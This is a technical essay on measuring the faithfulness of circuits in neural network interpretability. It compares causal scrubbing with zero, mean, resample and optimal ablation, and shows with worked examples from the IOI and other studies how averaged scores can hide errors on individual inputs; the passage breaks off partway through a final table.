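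In a comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, one of causal scrubbing's developers describes the method as a way to derive a strong prediction from a hypothesis. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis has a problem, but a false hypothesis can still lead to a true prediction.

### Where the averaging enters

The scrubbed loss is an average over original inputs and, for each one, over the random swaps:

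scrubbed loss = E*ₓ*[E*ₛ*[ℓ(*x*, *s*)]]

Here *x* is the original input, *s* is the set of replacements drawn for it, and ℓ is the loss on that run. The model's ordinary loss is an average over *x* alone. Loss recovered compares these averages rather than the losses on individual inputs, a choice other researchers have disputed.

Chan and colleagues scored each hypothesis about the parenthesis checker on 2,000 scrubbed runs drawn from 100,000 strings. Nearly every original string appears only once, with one set of swaps, so a high loss on that run could reflect either the string or an unlucky set of swaps. Telling these apart would require running the same string with many sets of swaps.

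Even this would not show how the network processed that string. Once the algorithm has drawn the first replacements, the original input affects the result only through its label and the features that those replacements had to share. In the three-digit example, (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) have the same expected scrubbed loss because both have the label True and the same value for D's feature. The score therefore describes a group of inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. This does not apply to a hypothesis that specifies only the important paths, because the original input still passes along them.

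Averaging over original inputs can also hide large differences between groups. The hypothesis with the plain count test had a loss of 1.31 on balanced strings and 0.25 on unbalanced ones. The gap was wider for a hypothesis that divided the horizon test by position in the string. It recovered 77% overall, but its loss was 3.61 on balanced strings, which implies a loss of about 0.04 on unbalanced ones. The head that carries this test signals a failure if there is one at any position, and with a separate replacement at each of up to 40 positions, at least one replacement often contained a sign of imbalance.

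The random swaps can also hide errors. Chan and colleagues refined the position-by-position hypothesis by splitting the activation at each position into contributions from different components and replacing each contribution separately. Loss recovered rose from 77% to 84%, apparently because mixing several inputs diluted the stray signs of imbalance. They consider this improvement unjustified because the refined hypothesis also allows all the contributions to come from one input. They suggest letting an adversary choose which activations to draw together, which could bring the score back to 77% in this case.

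## How the reference distribution changes what is explained

Researchers average a faithfulness score over an input distribution and take replacement activations from a reference distribution. Causal scrubbing uses one dataset for both, but the IOI test uses two-name prompts as inputs and ABC prompts for the replacements. Changing the input distribution affects how much each kind of prompt counts towards the average, while changing the reference distribution affects what the ablated components still contribute, and therefore how much of the behaviour the circuit has to produce without them.

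### Mixing groups of prompts

Suppose a circuit recovers 0.6 of the model's logit difference on one group of prompts and 1.1 on another, and the model's average logit difference is the same for both groups. The score for a mixture of the two groups is then the average of 0.6 and 1.1, weighted by each group's share of the prompts.

| Low-scoring group | High-scoring group | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
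| 50% of prompts | 50% of prompts | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.85 |
| 90% of prompts | 10% of prompts | 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.65 |

The circuit and the network are the same in both rows. If the model's logit difference were instead 4 in the low-scoring group and 2 in the other, an equal mixture of the two groups would score 0.77, because a ratio of averages gives more weight to prompts with larger logit differences.

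IOI prompts contain groups like these. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit scores systematically higher on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts. The 87% comes from a dataset that combines the two, so a different mixture would have given a different percentage. A balanced set of templates also may not match how often each order of names occurs in ordinary writing, so the average may not describe the model's tendency outside the dataset.

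### What ablation removes and what it keeps

Mean and resample ablation remove information that varies across the reference prompts and keep information that all of them share. To see what this does to the IOI task, suppose that a head outside the circuit writes three things at the word "for": *n*, which means that a name is due; *r*, which means that an earlier name was repeated; and *v*, which identifies a particular name. On the John-and-Mary prompt its output is

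*n* + *r* + *v*(Mary).

Real activations need not divide so neatly, but the example shows what each replacement leaves in place.

| Replacement | Value | What the head still contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over IOI prompts | *n* + *r* + average *v* | A name is due, and one was repeated |
| Mean over ABC prompts | *n* + average *v* | A name is due |
| Zero | 0 | Nothing |

Wang and colleagues chose ABC prompts because every IOI prompt repeats a name. An average over IOI prompts would keep that information and give the ablated network part of the solution.

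With ABC prompts as the reference, the disposition to be explained is roughly that, when a two-name sentence reaches a point where a name is due, the model tends to favour the name that occurs once over the name that occurs twice. With zero ablation, the disposition also includes favouring the name that occurs once over words that are not names, such as "the", at that point.

Miller and colleagues draw this distinction when they recommend zero ablation for a circuit that should include the mechanism for deciding to output a name, and mean ablation for one that should only choose the name. The contrast also depends on the score. The logit difference ignores every word except the two names, so losing the information that a name should come next lowers it only if the components that choose between the names depend on that information. A test of the broader disposition therefore also needs a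 score that takes other words into account, such as the probability of the correct name.

The recommendation also treats mean ablation as a single method, but the term describes a definite test only when the researcher specifies which prompts are averaged. A commenter on Miller and colleagues' post pointed out that an average over ordinary web text should work just as well as zero ablation for the broader question. Most web text doesn't stop just before a name, so the average would not carry the information that a name comes next. Miller and colleagues agreed that their wording had been imprecise.

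Zero ablation removes a component's usual output as well as anything specific to the task. In one case from the post *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1*, zero-ablating an attention head reduced a feature's activation by 57%, while mean-ablating the same head raised it by 7%. The feature apparently depended on the head's average output and hardly at all on how that output varied between inputs. Someone who used only zero ablation might conclude that the head passes information about the current input to the feature.

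### The X-Proportion model

When two ablations of a trained network disagree, it can be unclear whether that is because one of them is misleading. Miller and colleagues therefore examined a network whose algorithm they knew. They used Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, which then carries out the program exactly. Their X-Proportion model reads a sequence of characters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are *x*. For the sequence y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

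An MLP block marks which characters are *x*, and an attention head in the second layer averages these marks up to the current position. The head also has an edge directly from the input, but it uses this edge only for the position of each character.

Suppose a researcher ablates the direct edge by resampling from the sequence z, w, w, y, x. The characters differ from the original, but every position has the same positional code in both sequences. The head still receives the information it needs, averages the original marks, and outputs 0.4 at the end, so the edge can be left out of the circuit. Zero ablation deletes the positional codes, so the head no longer has information about which characters came earlier, and the edge has to be in the circuit.

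The "true" circuit therefore changes with the ablation, although the program does not. The two circuits give the same explanation of how the network computes the proportion, but they differ in whether supplying the positions counts as part of the task or as assumed background.

The choice of ablation affected an earlier comparison of methods for finding circuits. Conmy and colleagues defined the correct circuit as the edges needed under zero ablation, but the three search methods they tested used or approximated resample ablation, and none fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit as the edges needed under resample ablation. They also modified two of the methods to ablate edges instead of nodes. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly, so the earlier poor results came at least partly from scoring the methods against a circuit defined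 by a different kind of ablation.

### Ablation choices on trained models

In trained models, the same choices can change a score by a large amount. The IOI circuit's recovery rises to nearly 150% under edge ablation, and it also rises with the number of ABC prompts in each average. Miller and colleagues also found systematically lower recovery when they replaced activations with values from single ABC prompts (resample ablation) than with averages over 100 of them (mean ablation). The difference was statistically significant for node ablation but not for edge ablation.

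Miller and colleagues recommend ablating edges rather than nodes for any circuit that researchers specify by its edges, but they don't think there is a general answer on whether to use mean or resample ablation.

The effects of resampling and of the number of ABC prompts are probably related. Miller and colleagues suspect that when an average covers only a few prompts, leftover names from those prompts interfere with the circuit. If so, resampling should interfere most, because it uses a single prompt. Averaging over *n* independent prompts divides the single-prompt variance of the leftover information by *n*.

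Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other circuits. One is in a small attention-only model and fills in the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. In the original test, which ablated nodes by resampling, the circuit gave the right answer on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, the circuit did much better with mean replacements than with resampled ones. Its discoverers might have trusted it considerably more or less if they had run a different test.

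The other circuit helps Pythia-2.8B, a larger language model, recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. With mean ablation of the entire model, accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing among three sports. With resample ablation, both the fully ablated model and the circuit scored 0%. Each replacement came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, so the ablated components promoted a wrong answer. The circuit had to overcome this influence as well as work without the other components' help. The 0% does not refute the claim of the circuit's discoverers, who only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact. It does show how much harder the task becomes when the replacements contain a competing answer.

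### Averaging before a nonlinear network

Mean and resample ablation would agree on average if everything after the ablated activation were linear. Let *f*(*a*) be the network's output when the researcher sets that activation to *a* and holds the prompt fixed. Mean ablation calculates *f*(E[*a*]), while averaging over many resample ablations estimates E[*f*(*a*)].

Suppose the activation is −2 on half the reference prompts and 2 on the rest, and a later component outputs max(0, *a*). The mean activation is 0, so mean ablation gives an output of 0. Resampling gives 0 half the time and 2 half the time, for an average of 1. The two methods disagree even though they use the same reference prompts. For a smooth function of one activation, the gap is approximately

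E[*f*(*a*)] − *f*(E[*a*]) ≈ ½ × *f*″(E[*a*]) × Var(*a*).

The gap grows with the curvature of *f* and with the variance of the activation over the reference prompts. A transformer has many nonlinear steps, including the MLP blocks and the softmax that sets attention weights. A more varied reference distribution can therefore widen the gap as well as remove more information.

An appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives three objections to zero and mean ablation. One is that these ablations can put the network in a state that never arises in normal use. If an activation's values lie in a ring, for example, their mean lies in the empty centre, where training has not constrained the network's behaviour.

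Mean ablation can also make a module's apparent importance depend on errors the network already makes. Suppose a model predicts a number, and setting one of its modules to its mean value raises the prediction, even though the module's normal variation has no effect on the prompts under study. If the model's predictions on these prompts are usually too high, mean ablation makes the errors worse and the module looks important, but if they are usually too low, the same ablation improves the score. Replacing the module's value with a random one from its normal variation avoids this problem because it doesn't change the prediction.

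The remaining objection is that a constant removes variation the network relies on. The appendix describes a model with three modules, M1, M2 and M3, trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. The model normally uses M1 and M2. When dropout disables M2, the model uses M3 instead and performs almost as well.

Now suppose that M2's average output is zero and a researcher claims that M2 is unimportant. Zero and mean ablation both set its output to zero, as dropout does. The model switches to M3 and its performance barely falls, so the false claim appears to be true. Resampling instead replaces M2's output with an ordinary one from a different input. The model relies on that output and performs significantly worse, which shows that the claim is false. In a faithfulness test, mean ablation would therefore give a high score to a circuit that left out M2.

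The Redwood researchers call the example "somewhat unrealistic", but GPT-2 small does something similar when its name movers are knocked out and backup heads take over. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation for those knockouts, so the small drop in logit difference shows that the network can do the task without the name movers' varying output, but not how it would respond if they confidently copied the wrong name.

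These objections support resampling, but Miller and colleagues point out that it biases the model toward a particular wrong output. They said this in the discussion of their post, after a commenter asked why anyone would want mean ablation except as an approximation that takes less compute. They also replied that mean ablation takes no less compute than resampling, since both methods substitute one value for another. The commenter explained that they were comparing mean ablation with averaging the results over every possible replacement, E[*f*(*a*)], which takes more compute. On this view, mean ablation and a single resample are both rough estimates of that average.

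Averaging over many replacements addresses Miller and colleagues' concern for the IOI task but not for the athlete test. ABC names are independent of the names in the IOI prompt, so one replacement may favour "Gary" and the next "Nora", but they don't consistently favour "John" over "Mary". In the athlete test, every replacement comes from a different sport than the original athlete, so more draws would only measure the bias toward wrong answers more precisely. Drawing athletes without regard to sport would fix this, but it changes the reference distribution.

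A commenter on *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warns that, under zero or mean ablation, a search with enough nodes to choose from can get almost any output from a very small circuit by ablating important nodes whose effects cancel out. This cancellation is harder to maintain when the replacement values change from run to run.

### Choosing the replacement by optimisation

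Instead of taking a replacement from reference prompts, a researcher can look for the constant that does the least damage. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the replacement for a component as

*a*\* = arg min*ₐ* E*ₓ*[*L*(*M*(*x* | do(component = *a*)), *M*(*x*))].

Here *L* measures how far the ablated model's prediction is from the intact model's. For the circuits, *L* is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Gradient descent starts from the component's mean and adjusts it.

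Li and Janson argue that an ablation can harm a model by deletion, which removes information about the current input, or by spoofing, which inserts misleading information. The misleading information may make the model treat the input as a different one, or may conflict with what other components contribute. Only the harm from deletion measures what the ablated component was contributing, so the best ablation adds the least spoofing.

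Among replacements that carry no information about the current input, *a*\* gives the lowest expected loss. To prove this, let *g*(*a*) be the average loss when every input gets the constant *a*. A random replacement that does not depend on the input has an expected loss of E[*g*(*a*)], which cannot be lower than the minimum of *g*, *g*(*a*\*). This result covers zero ablation, mean ablation over the task's prompts, and resampling from those prompts.

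The differences are large in practice. For the median attention head or MLP block on IOI, optimal ablation increased loss 11% as much as zero ablation did, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. Li and Janson attribute the extra loss from the other methods to spoofing. They also searched for circuits that stay close to the full model's predictions. At 1,000 edges, circuits found with optimal ablation had 62% lower loss than those found with mean ablation and 88% lower loss than those found with resampling.

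Li and Janson also draw some support from the hand-built IOI circuit. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the hand-built one, while under the other methods even smaller circuits beat it by about 85%. They argue that a score should rate the hand-built circuit highly because that circuit rests on a detailed understanding of the model. This argument is weaker than the proof because it assumes the circuit is broadly right, which a faithfulness score is supposed to test.

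Optimal ablation also changes what the circuit has to explain. It has no separate reference distribution, because it fits its constants to the task's own prompts. Every IOI prompt requires a name as its answer and contains a repeated name, so the constants can encode both facts if that helps the circuit. If every prompt in a task had the same answer, a constant could supply it. The method therefore measures how well a circuit can perform when the rest of the network is in the most helpful fixed state. This is a good measure of what information the circuit needs from the current input, but a more lenient test of whether the circuit can produce the behaviour by itself.

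### Prompts that repeat both names

A more helpful state can also arise by accident. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan et al., 2024) tests the IOI circuit on prompts that repeat the correct name as well as the wrong one. The DoubleIO format takes an ordinary IOI prompt about John and Mary and adds a short statement, such as "Mary was happy", before John's second mention. TripleIO prompts mention Mary a third time. A procedure that discards every repeated name should fail on both formats, and one that discards the most frequent name should fail on TripleIO.

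GPT-2 small still preferred the correct name on about 89% of DoubleIO prompts, although its logit difference fell. The circuit's logit difference fell much less.

| | Original IOI | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model's logit difference | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Circuit's logit difference | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Recovery | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

Nainani and colleagues traced the excess to the ablation. In the published circuit, only the second mention of the subject, "John", has a path to the heads that detect repeated names. The test mean-ablates the paths from all the other tokens, including the second "Mary". In the intact network, these heads can detect that both names are repeated, but in the circuit they can detect only the repeated "John". The circuit therefore suppresses "John" and outputs "Mary".

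Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking, after the label S2 for the subject's second mention. They observed it in the attention of individual heads. One head, whose output steers the name movers away from a name, divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model. In the circuit, it attends to "John" more than twice as much. The researchers specified the path by its grammatical role, and in these prompts that role always belongs to the wrong answer, so the ablation effectively gives the circuit the correct one.

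Restoring the paths from the extra mentions of Mary, to make the circuit more faithful, took 10 edges for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO beyond the original 110. The circuit's logit difference fell to 1.621 on DoubleIO and 0.974 on TripleIO, or 77% and 79% of the full model's. The expanded circuits contain the same 26 heads as the original, which is evidence that GPT-2 small uses the same heads for all three formats. But the original list of edges is misleading about what those heads do when both names repeat.

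The original prompts could not have revealed the problem, because the correct name appears only once in each and there is no competing evidence to remove. Adding DoubleIO prompts to the dataset might not have revealed it either. Based on the figures in the table, an equal mixture of original and DoubleIO prompts would give a recovery of 1.04, which is closer to 1 than either group's score.

### Choosing between circuits under different replacements

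Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits, so a replacement that distorts scores may lead them to choose the wrong one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. For each circuit they calculated two quantities:

- *F* is the faithfulness score, the negative of the average KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's. They calculated it with resample, mean and zero ablation.
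- *Q* is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model on separate prompts. They always calculated it with resample ablation. For the Greater-Than task, where the model has to complete a year with a later one, they instead counted how often the completion was valid.

A pair is misranked if the circuit with the higher *F* has the lower *Q*. Geng and colleagues first made circuits by randomly replacing some components of published circuits with others. They then repeated the comparison on circuits from four automatic search methods.

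| Circuits compared | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited IOI circuits | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Edited Greater-Than circuits | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Edited Python documentation circuits | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Edited acronym circuits | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| Circuits from search methods, all four tasks | 18.0% | 27.6% | 41.2% |

Resampling had the lowest error rate on every task, and its errors tended to be less serious. In misranked pairs of edited Greater-Than circuits, the circuit with the better score had a *Q* about 1 percentage point lower on average under resampling but 26 points lower under zero ablation. Mean ablation did worse than zero ablation on IOI and better on the other tasks.

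Geng and colleagues propose that the replacements change the conditions in which a circuit operates, and that some circuits tolerate the change better than others. This is close to what Li and Janson call spoofing. To test the explanation, Geng and colleagues restored some of the intact network's signals outside the circuits for 100 misranked pairs. For 96 pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking. Trying up to 50 restorations per pair made it easier to find one that changed the ranking, but they counted a correction only if it also held on separate prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

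The comparison favours resampling, because *Q* also uses resample ablation. A circuit that performs well with resampled activations will tend to score well on both measures, however it performs with means or zeros. Some of the misrankings under resampling may arise because *F* compares whole probability distributions while *Q* compares only answers, but none can come from a change of replacement. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without using its mechanism. Their results show that the choice of replacement can reverse a preference between two circuits, but they cannot establish which replacement best identifies the mechanism.

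## How errors on single inputs cancel in an average

Even when researchers agree on the circuit and the replacement values, a circuit whose output is higher than the model's on some inputs and lower on others may match the model almost exactly on average. How much of this error the average hides depends on whether researchers compare the two on each input before averaging, or average first and then compare.

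### Bias and spread

Let the signed error on a prompt *x* be the circuit's score minus the model's:

*d*(*x*) = *F*(*x*) − *M*(*x*)

The score can be a logit difference or a loss. Let *d* be the circuit's score minus the model's on a single prompt. Subtracting the model's average score from the circuit's gives the average signed error, E[*d*], where positive and negative errors offset each other. If *d* is +*k* on half the prompts and −*k* on the other half, E[*d*] is zero, but the average absolute error, E|*d*|, is *k*. Since *k* can be any size, an average signed error of zero is compatible with an average absolute error of any size. However, E|*d*| is never smaller than the absolute value of E[*d*], so a large gap between the circuit's and model's average scores does mean large errors on at least some prompts.

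A standard identity separates what the gap measures from what it misses:

E[*d*²] = (E[*d*])² + Var(*d*)

The average squared error is the squared bias plus the variance of the errors, and the difference between two averages reveals only the bias. For the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues, the bias is 3.10 − 3.56, or −0.46. Suppose for simplicity that the model's logit difference is 3.56 on every prompt. Two very different circuits would then have the same bias:

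| | 3.10 on every prompt | 5.00 on half, 1.20 on half |
|---|---|---|
| Average signed error, E[*d*] | −0.46 | −0.46 |
| Average absolute error, E\|*d*\| | 0.46 | 1.90 |
| Squared bias | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Variance | 0 | 3.61 |
| Average squared error, E[*d*²] | 0.21 | 3.82 |

Testing on more prompts gives a more precise estimate of a circuit's bias but does not reduce its errors on individual prompts. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error of the second circuit's bias is 1.90 / √10,000, or 0.019, but the circuit would still be off by 1.90 on a typical prompt.

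### Two false hypotheses that recover the full loss

The two counterexamples in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* use small hand-built models, so it is certain that the hypotheses are false.

In one example, the inputs are the four possible pairs of bits, in equal numbers. The correct answer is the XOR of the two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. The model always returns the first bit, but a researcher claims that it returns the second. Under that hypothesis, causal scrubbing may replace an input with any input that has the same second bit, which makes the first bit random. The loss is the absolute difference between the model's output and the correct answer.

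| Input | Correct answer | Model's output | Model's loss | Expected scrubbed loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Scrubbing changes the expected loss by 0.5 on every input, but the average loss stays at 0.5. (A simulation with 10,000 resamples gave 0.51, which the researchers attributed to sampling noise.) The researchers describe the unchanged average as recovering 100% of the loss, though strictly the percentage is undefined. The model does no better than chance, so there is no performance for a hypothesis to recover. Shuffling the labels also gives a loss of 0.5, so the formula for loss recovered becomes (0.5 − 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.5), or 0/0.

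The other example avoids this problem. Each input is a list of digits from 0 to 9 followed by a last element that is either +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the sum of the list. The model computes the sum but always adds 2, so its absolute error is 2 on every input. The false hypothesis is that the last element doesn't matter, which lets causal scrubbing replace it at random. Take a list that begins 3, 5, 4:

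| Last element | Replacement | Correct answer | Scrubbed output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 13 | 15 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 11 | 13 | 2 |
| −1 | +1 | 11 | 15 | 4 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average error is still 2. Shuffled labels give an average error of 6, so loss recovered is (6 − 2) / (6 − 2), or 100%. But the expected error has fallen from 2 to 1 on lists that end in +1 and risen from 2 to 3 on lists that end in −1.

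The cancellation is exact here only because the loss is the absolute error. With squared error, the model's loss would be 4 and the scrubbed loss would be 6, because an error of 4 raises the average more than an error of 0 lowers it. But this difference would be easy to miss in a percentage. With three digits before the last element, shuffled labels would give a squared error of 55.5, and the false hypothesis would recover 96%.

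*Practical Pitfalls* warns that cancellation is more likely when the model performs badly. For a loss that cannot be negative, there is a simple limit on how much can cancel. Scrubbing can lower the loss on an input by no more than the model's own loss there. If the model's average loss is *m*, the improvements therefore average at most *m*, and

E|*d*| ≤ E[*d*] + 2*m*.

The parenthesis checker of Chan and colleagues has an ordinary loss of 0.0003, so the average absolute change in its loss is within 0.0006 of the average change. The hypotheses about the checker may have other flaws, but improvements on some strings can't be offsetting much damage on others.

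Miller and colleagues report that the Python documentation circuit scored 58% and the full model 56%. If the circuit is right on every prompt that the model gets right, the two differ in correctness on only 2% of prompts. But the circuit could instead be right on all of the 44% that the model gets wrong, plus another 14%, and then they would differ on 86% of prompts. Average logit differences put no such limit on how far the two can differ, because a circuit can overshoot the model's logit difference on any prompt, however well the model does there.

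### Comparing before averaging

This problem is hard to avoid in a clinical trial, because each patient takes either the drug or the placebo, and nobody can observe how the same patient would have done at the same moment on the other. If the trial estimates an average effect of zero, the drug may do nothing, or it may help half the patients and harm the other half. Researchers who study networks, however, can run the intact model and the ablated one on the same prompt and record both results. This lets them measure the ablation's effect on each prompt, and they lose that information only if they report just the average.

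One remedy is to take the size of each error before averaging. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, define faithfulness in this way. In their notation, *s* is a score for an output given the correct answer *y*, and the measure for a single example is

*F*(*M*, *C*, *x*, *y*) = |*s*(*M*(*x*), *y*) − *s*(*C*(*x*), *y*)|ᵏ, with *k* = 1 or 2.

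The circuit's faithfulness score is the average of *F* over the dataset. It measures error, so lower is better. With *k* = 1 it is E|*d*|, and with *k* = 2 it is E[*d*²]. Errors on different prompts can no longer cancel, because |*d*| and *d*² are never negative. The average absolute change in expected loss is 0.5 in the XOR example and 1 in the offset example. Either value would show that the hypothesis is false.

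Causal scrubbing averages over random swaps as well as over inputs, so errors can cancel even on a single input. Suppose the model's loss on an input is 2 and the permitted swaps change it to 0 or 4 with equal probability. The expected scrubbed loss on that input is still 2. To detect these errors, the researcher has to take the absolute difference between the scrubbed and original losses on each run, before averaging over the swaps.

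Comparing losses one input at a time can still miss differences, because two different outputs can have the same loss. If the correct sum is 13, outputs of 15 and 11 both have an error of 2. A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls* therefore argued for comparing the circuit's outputs with the intact model's instead of comparing each with the labels. For a language model, this could mean measuring the KL divergence between the two predicted distributions, which Shi and colleagues also allow as a choice of *F*. For a model that outputs a number, one can keep the original loss and use the intact model's outputs as the labels.

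This changes the score for both counterexamples. In the XOR case, the scrubbed output disagrees with the model's output half the time, which is no better than shuffling the model's outputs, so loss recovered goes from 100% (or 0/0) to 0%. In the offset case, the scrubbed output differs from the model's by 2 half the time and otherwise matches it. The average difference is 1, compared with about 5.8 for shuffled outputs, so the false hypothesis recovers about 83% instead of 100%. The score is still high because the last element, which the hypothesis leaves out, has little influence on the sum. Someone who saw only the percentage might still accept the hypothesis.

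KL divergence covers every word in the vocabulary, so on a task like IOI, a circuit that gets the preference between "Mary" and "John" exactly right will still score badly if it gives the wrong probability to "the". The absolute error in the logit difference measures only the preference between the two names, and because it is never negative, errors on different inputs can't cancel in the average.

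Errors can still cancel in some tests that compare single inputs. Shi and colleagues also test whether a circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other on a random example. None of the four circuits they examined in trained transformers passed, which means that in each case either the circuit or the model is better more often. But a circuit can pass this test and still be wrong on every prompt. If its logit difference is 2 too high on half the prompts and 2 too low on the rest, it outperforms the model exactly half the time. A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls* suggested a version of the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of the positive ones with those of the negative ones. This test has the same weakness when the errors are symmetric.

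*Practical Pitfalls* recommends looking at individual inputs instead of the average, and reports that people at Redwood Research had begun to do so. It also explains that the average persists because someone who is repeatedly revising a hypothesis wants a single number to see whether it is improving.

### What an average absolute error guarantees

An average of errors that cannot be negative puts limits on single inputs, which an average of signed errors does not. Let *e* be the average error and *t* any positive threshold. If a share *q* of the inputs have an error of *t* or more, they contribute at least *q* × *t* to the average. This cannot exceed *e*, so

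*q* ≤ *e* / *t*.

The same reasoning applies to groups. If a group makes up a share *p* of the inputs, its errors contribute *p* times the group's average, and therefore

average error in the group ≤ *e* / *p*.

If a circuit's logit difference is off by 0.5 on average, at most 25% of the prompts can have an error of 2 or more. A group with half the prompts, such as one of the two name orders in a balanced IOI dataset, can have an average error of at most 1. A group with 10% of the prompts could have an average error of 5, and a single prompt in a dataset of 1,000 could be off by 500. These limits can't be tightened without more information, because they are reached when all the error falls on one group and the other prompts have none.

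An average squared error gives a tighter limit on large errors. If E[*d*²] is 0.25, at most about 6% of the prompts (0.25 / 2²) can be off by 2 or more.

The limit for groups also applies to new mixtures of the same prompts. If no prompt becomes more than *w* times as common as before, the average error grows by at most a factor of *w*. There is no limit for prompts that were absent from the dataset, such as those that repeat both names, which the original IOI test did not include.

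In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that many largely different circuits can be faithful on the same task. They call a circuit ε-faithful on a dataset if its accuracy is at most ε below the full model's. They say that such a circuit is also faithful on any subset of the dataset, even a single prompt, "up to the same tolerance".

This does not follow from their definition. Suppose the model is right on all of 100 prompts and the circuit is right on 90, so that ε is 0.1. On the 10 prompts that the circuit gets wrong, its accuracy is 100 points below the model's. When the model makes no mistakes, the definition does imply the limit above, that the drop in a group is at most ε / *p*. When the model does make mistakes, even this limit no longer follows, because prompts that only the circuit gets right can offset the circuit's errors. If the model is right on only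 one half of the prompts and the circuit on only the other half, ε is zero, but accuracy falls from 100% to 0% on the half that the model gets right.

The difference matters for one of the paper's circuits, which has only three edges and an accuracy of 86.7% on IOI, compared with 100% for the full model. If all its errors fell on one name order and the dataset had equal numbers of both, its accuracy on that order would be about 73%.

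The paper's main theorem does not depend on the mistaken claim, because it uses a stricter assumption about every prompt. Chen and colleagues assume that the model's highest logit always exceeds the next by at least γ, and that ablation changes each logit by at most δ, where δ is less than γ / 2. Even if the highest logit falls by δ and a competitor rises by δ, the gap narrows by only 2δ, which is less than γ. With a gap of 1.0 and changes of at most 0.4, for example, the model's answer still leads by at least 0.2. The circuit therefore gives the model's answer on every prompt, and hence on every subset of prompts. A researcher would have to measure the logit changes on each prompt to check this assumption, because an average accuracy cannot establish that it holds.

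### Whether harmless errors need explaining

Some participants in the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls* disagreed that researchers should always compare outputs before averaging, because they had different views about what an explanation of a network is for.

One of them defended the average loss by arguing that researchers sometimes want to explain the average itself. They may want to know why a model does well on a validation set, in the hope of predicting whether it will do well elsewhere. Suppose that parts of the network interfere with each other and add random noise to its outputs. An explanation that leaves out the noise will have a poor KL divergence, though understanding the noise would not help with the prediction. The same is true of a heuristic that is active on some inputs but has no effect on average performance. At the extreme, requiring explanations to match every output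 would mean having to explain what a randomly initialised network does, even though it has learned nothing.

Another participant answered that such errors show that the explanation is inadequate. Suppose a researcher says that part of a network computes a function *f*, when it computes *f* plus a multiple of another function *g*. The claim is false, and a measure that overlooks *g* lets people pass off the faults in a spurious hypothesis as small random fluctuations. Or suppose the hypothesis is that only the sign of an activation matters. Doubling the activation should then not change the outputs. If it does, the activation's magnitude matters too, even if the average loss stays the same.

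This participant also argued that relying on the average can make it harder to predict how a network will behave on other data. On a new distribution, a heuristic that hardly helped before may be crucial, and a memorised pattern that added only harmless noise may ruin performance. A network with a very general solution will contain parts that check for exceptions, and on a narrow dataset these may make no difference to the average. Someone who ignores them could wrongly conclude that the network's solution is narrow and will not generalise.

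The second argument is stronger when the aim is to predict behaviour on new inputs. Errors cancel only in a particular mixture of inputs. In the offset example, they cancel because half the lists end in +1. If 90% of the tested lists ended in −1, while the replacements still came equally from both kinds, the average scrubbed error would be 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1, or 2.8, and the failure would be obvious. The defence of the average better suits a narrower question, such as why the loss on this dataset is as low as it is.

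The network gives the same output each time it receives the same prompt, and with fixed replacement values, the circuit's error on that prompt is also the same every time, so "noise" isn't obviously the right word for these errors. Calling them noise implies that they have no pattern worth knowing about. Researchers can check this by testing whether *d*(*x*) varies with something identifiable, such as the order of the names or the last element of a list, as it does in both counterexamples. Finding no pattern is a better reason to ignore the errors than knowing only that they average to zero.

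### Choosing the worst swaps

Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers of causal scrubbing, suggested a different response in the same discussion. A true hypothesis should survive any set of swaps it permits, so researchers could look for the set that makes it look worst instead of choosing all the swaps at random. He described this as letting an adversary add claims to the hypothesis. Each added claim forbids some swaps, and the algorithm draws at random from those that remain.

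Another commenter proposed replacing a whole group of equivalent values with a single member of the group, chosen to do the most damage. One could go further and choose the worst replacement separately for each input. These proposals sound alike, but they give different results on the two counterexamples:

| Choice of swaps | XOR: average loss | Offset sum: average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 0.5 | 2 |
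| Random, from all permitted swaps | 0.5 | 2 |
| Random, after an adversary forbids some swaps | 0.75 | 2 |
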